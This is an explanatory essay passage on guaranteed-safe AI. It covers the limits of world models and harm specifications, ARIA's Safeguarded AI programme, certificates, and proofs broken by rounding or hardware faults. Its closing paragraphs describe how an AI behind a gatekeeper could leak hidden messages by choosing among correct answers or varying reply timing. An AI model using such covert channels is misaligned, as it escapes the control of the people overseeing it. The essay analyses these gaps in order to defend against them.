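A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when knowledge is poor, but the weakened guarantee may not be useful. In the grid where the robot could slide anywhere, the model represented this uncertainty accurately, but the guarantee was empty.

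The paper also argues that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world that well, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives this some support, since it shows that an agent competent at enough goals encodes the probabilities of its environment. But a model good enough for an attacker may not be good enough for a shield, which has to be right about every action it permits and not just one plan.

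The third reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over a test whose assumptions nobody wrote down, because experts can examine and correct the model, but the assumptions may still be false.

The DNA machine example shows where the two sides disagree. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens, which requires only a list of banned sequences and no model of the body. Supporters have also suggested a machine that makes only sequences approved by a biosafety board. Both machines seem feasible, and either could prevent some attacks. But the proof would establish only that the machine follows its list. A list of banned sequences misses pathogens that nobody has thought of, and a list of permitted ones excludes most new medicines until the board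 has judged them. The board would therefore have to answer Dickson's question of which sequences are dangerous.

Defining harm can be as difficult as modelling the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

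The paper's examples vary greatly in this respect. When an AI translates a program into another language, the specification is that the new program does the same thing as the old one and has none of the security flaws on a given list. Even this is difficult in general, but it is a mathematical question. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which restates the problem. For a system that diagnoses diseases, the world model is a model of the human body.

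Critics complain that supporters justify the approach by calling for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI, but defend its feasibility with examples of narrow, well-understood systems. Supporters reply that many narrow guarantees would still be valuable, since a dangerous AI can do less damage if power stations and laboratories run on verified software. That seems right, but those guarantees cover only the facilities' software and don't make a general-purpose AI safe to talk to.

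### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Critics also complain that supporters have described the approach at length without a convincing demonstration. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, started a programme in 2024 to provide one. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, says the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper.

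The programme has since changed direction. ARIA stopped a competition to fund specialised AI for the gatekeeper system and moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained that he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and that he would probably have chosen no team. ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, and made cybersecurity the priority.

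ARIA says it made the later change because AI had advanced faster than it projected. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface, but no longer believed that dangerous models might be kept from open release. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on verifying software that AI writes, so its success would be evidence for proof-carrying code more than for containing a powerful AI.

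The tools are meant to handle systems too large for a procedure like the one that built the grid shield. One method Ammann describes is a neural certificate, in which a network finds evidence that a much simpler program can check. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes work on one kind, the supermartingale certificate. On the grid, such a certificate could assign 1 to the pit, 1/2 to C2, 1/4 to C1 and 0 to every floor square. If the robot always chooses "left" and slides half the time on ice, then from C1 it reaches C2 or B1 with equal probability, and the average of their numbers is 1/4, which is C1's own number. From C2, it reaches the pit or B2 with equal probability, and the average is 1/2, which is C2's own number. If the average never rises from one step to the next, no number is negative, and the pit has the number 1, then the number at the starting square is an upper bound on the probability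 of ever falling in. For a power grid, a network could propose the numbers, and the guarantee would hold even if nobody knew how it found them.

So far, the programme has reported mostly preparatory work on its applications. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described, and it is working with industrial partners. The best evidence that verified software resists attack comes from HACMS, an older programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, which Ammann cites. In tests on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by experts. But the work needed for a proof has historically grown steeply with the size of the software, and ARIA is betting that AI will change this.

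ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a stricter test that is still to come. ARIA is offering £20 million to between three and six teams to build security software fit for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Other teams will then attack the software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page lists 31 October 2026 as the next deadline for proposals, and the programme ends in late 2027.

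### A correct proof about a different machine

Attacks on real systems are a valuable test because a proof can be free of mistakes and still describe something other than the product. Arithmetic provides a simple example. Suppose a version of the toy program Echo multiplies its input by

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000

before printing it. In exact arithmetic this factor is 1, so the program prints the number it receives, and a verifier can prove that it never prints the forbidden 0. But neural networks often run on 32-bit numbers, which hold only about seven significant digits. The chip rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, the factor becomes 0, and the program prints 0 every time. If the chip subtracts before it adds 1, the factor is 1 again.

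*No Soundness in the Real World* exploits gaps of this kind to make neural network verifiers give wrong results. A verifier can include the rounding in its calculation, but it needs the precision of the numbers and the order of the operations. The proof may no longer apply if the company moves the network to a different chip.

Hardware can also fail in ways that no description of the software includes. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting their hardware's physical properties. It proposes extending the proofs to the hardware, using sensors, memory and processors that reveal any tampering and whose designs come with proofs based on physics. This would eliminate many attacks, but the proofs would still cover only the physical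 effects included in the model of the hardware.

The recipient of a certificate also needs to know that it applies to the system in use. Ammann lists this as an open problem, since a regulator who didn't do the verification needs a good reason to believe that the proof is about this particular product.

A model can also leave out a channel through which the AI affects the world. Suppose a gatekeeper releases an AI's answer only with a proof that the answer is correct. If a question has 1,024 correct answers, the AI can send a hidden 10-bit message by choosing among them. If the gatekeeper also requires a proof that no other answer is correct, the AI can only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit.

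That calculation assumes that only the answer leaves the machine. If the AI can also choose between replying after one second or two, each reply carries an extra bit, and a thousand replies carry enough extra bits for a 125-character message. The gatekeeper can prevent this by releasing every reply after exactly ten seconds, but only if its designers anticipate that timing can carry information.
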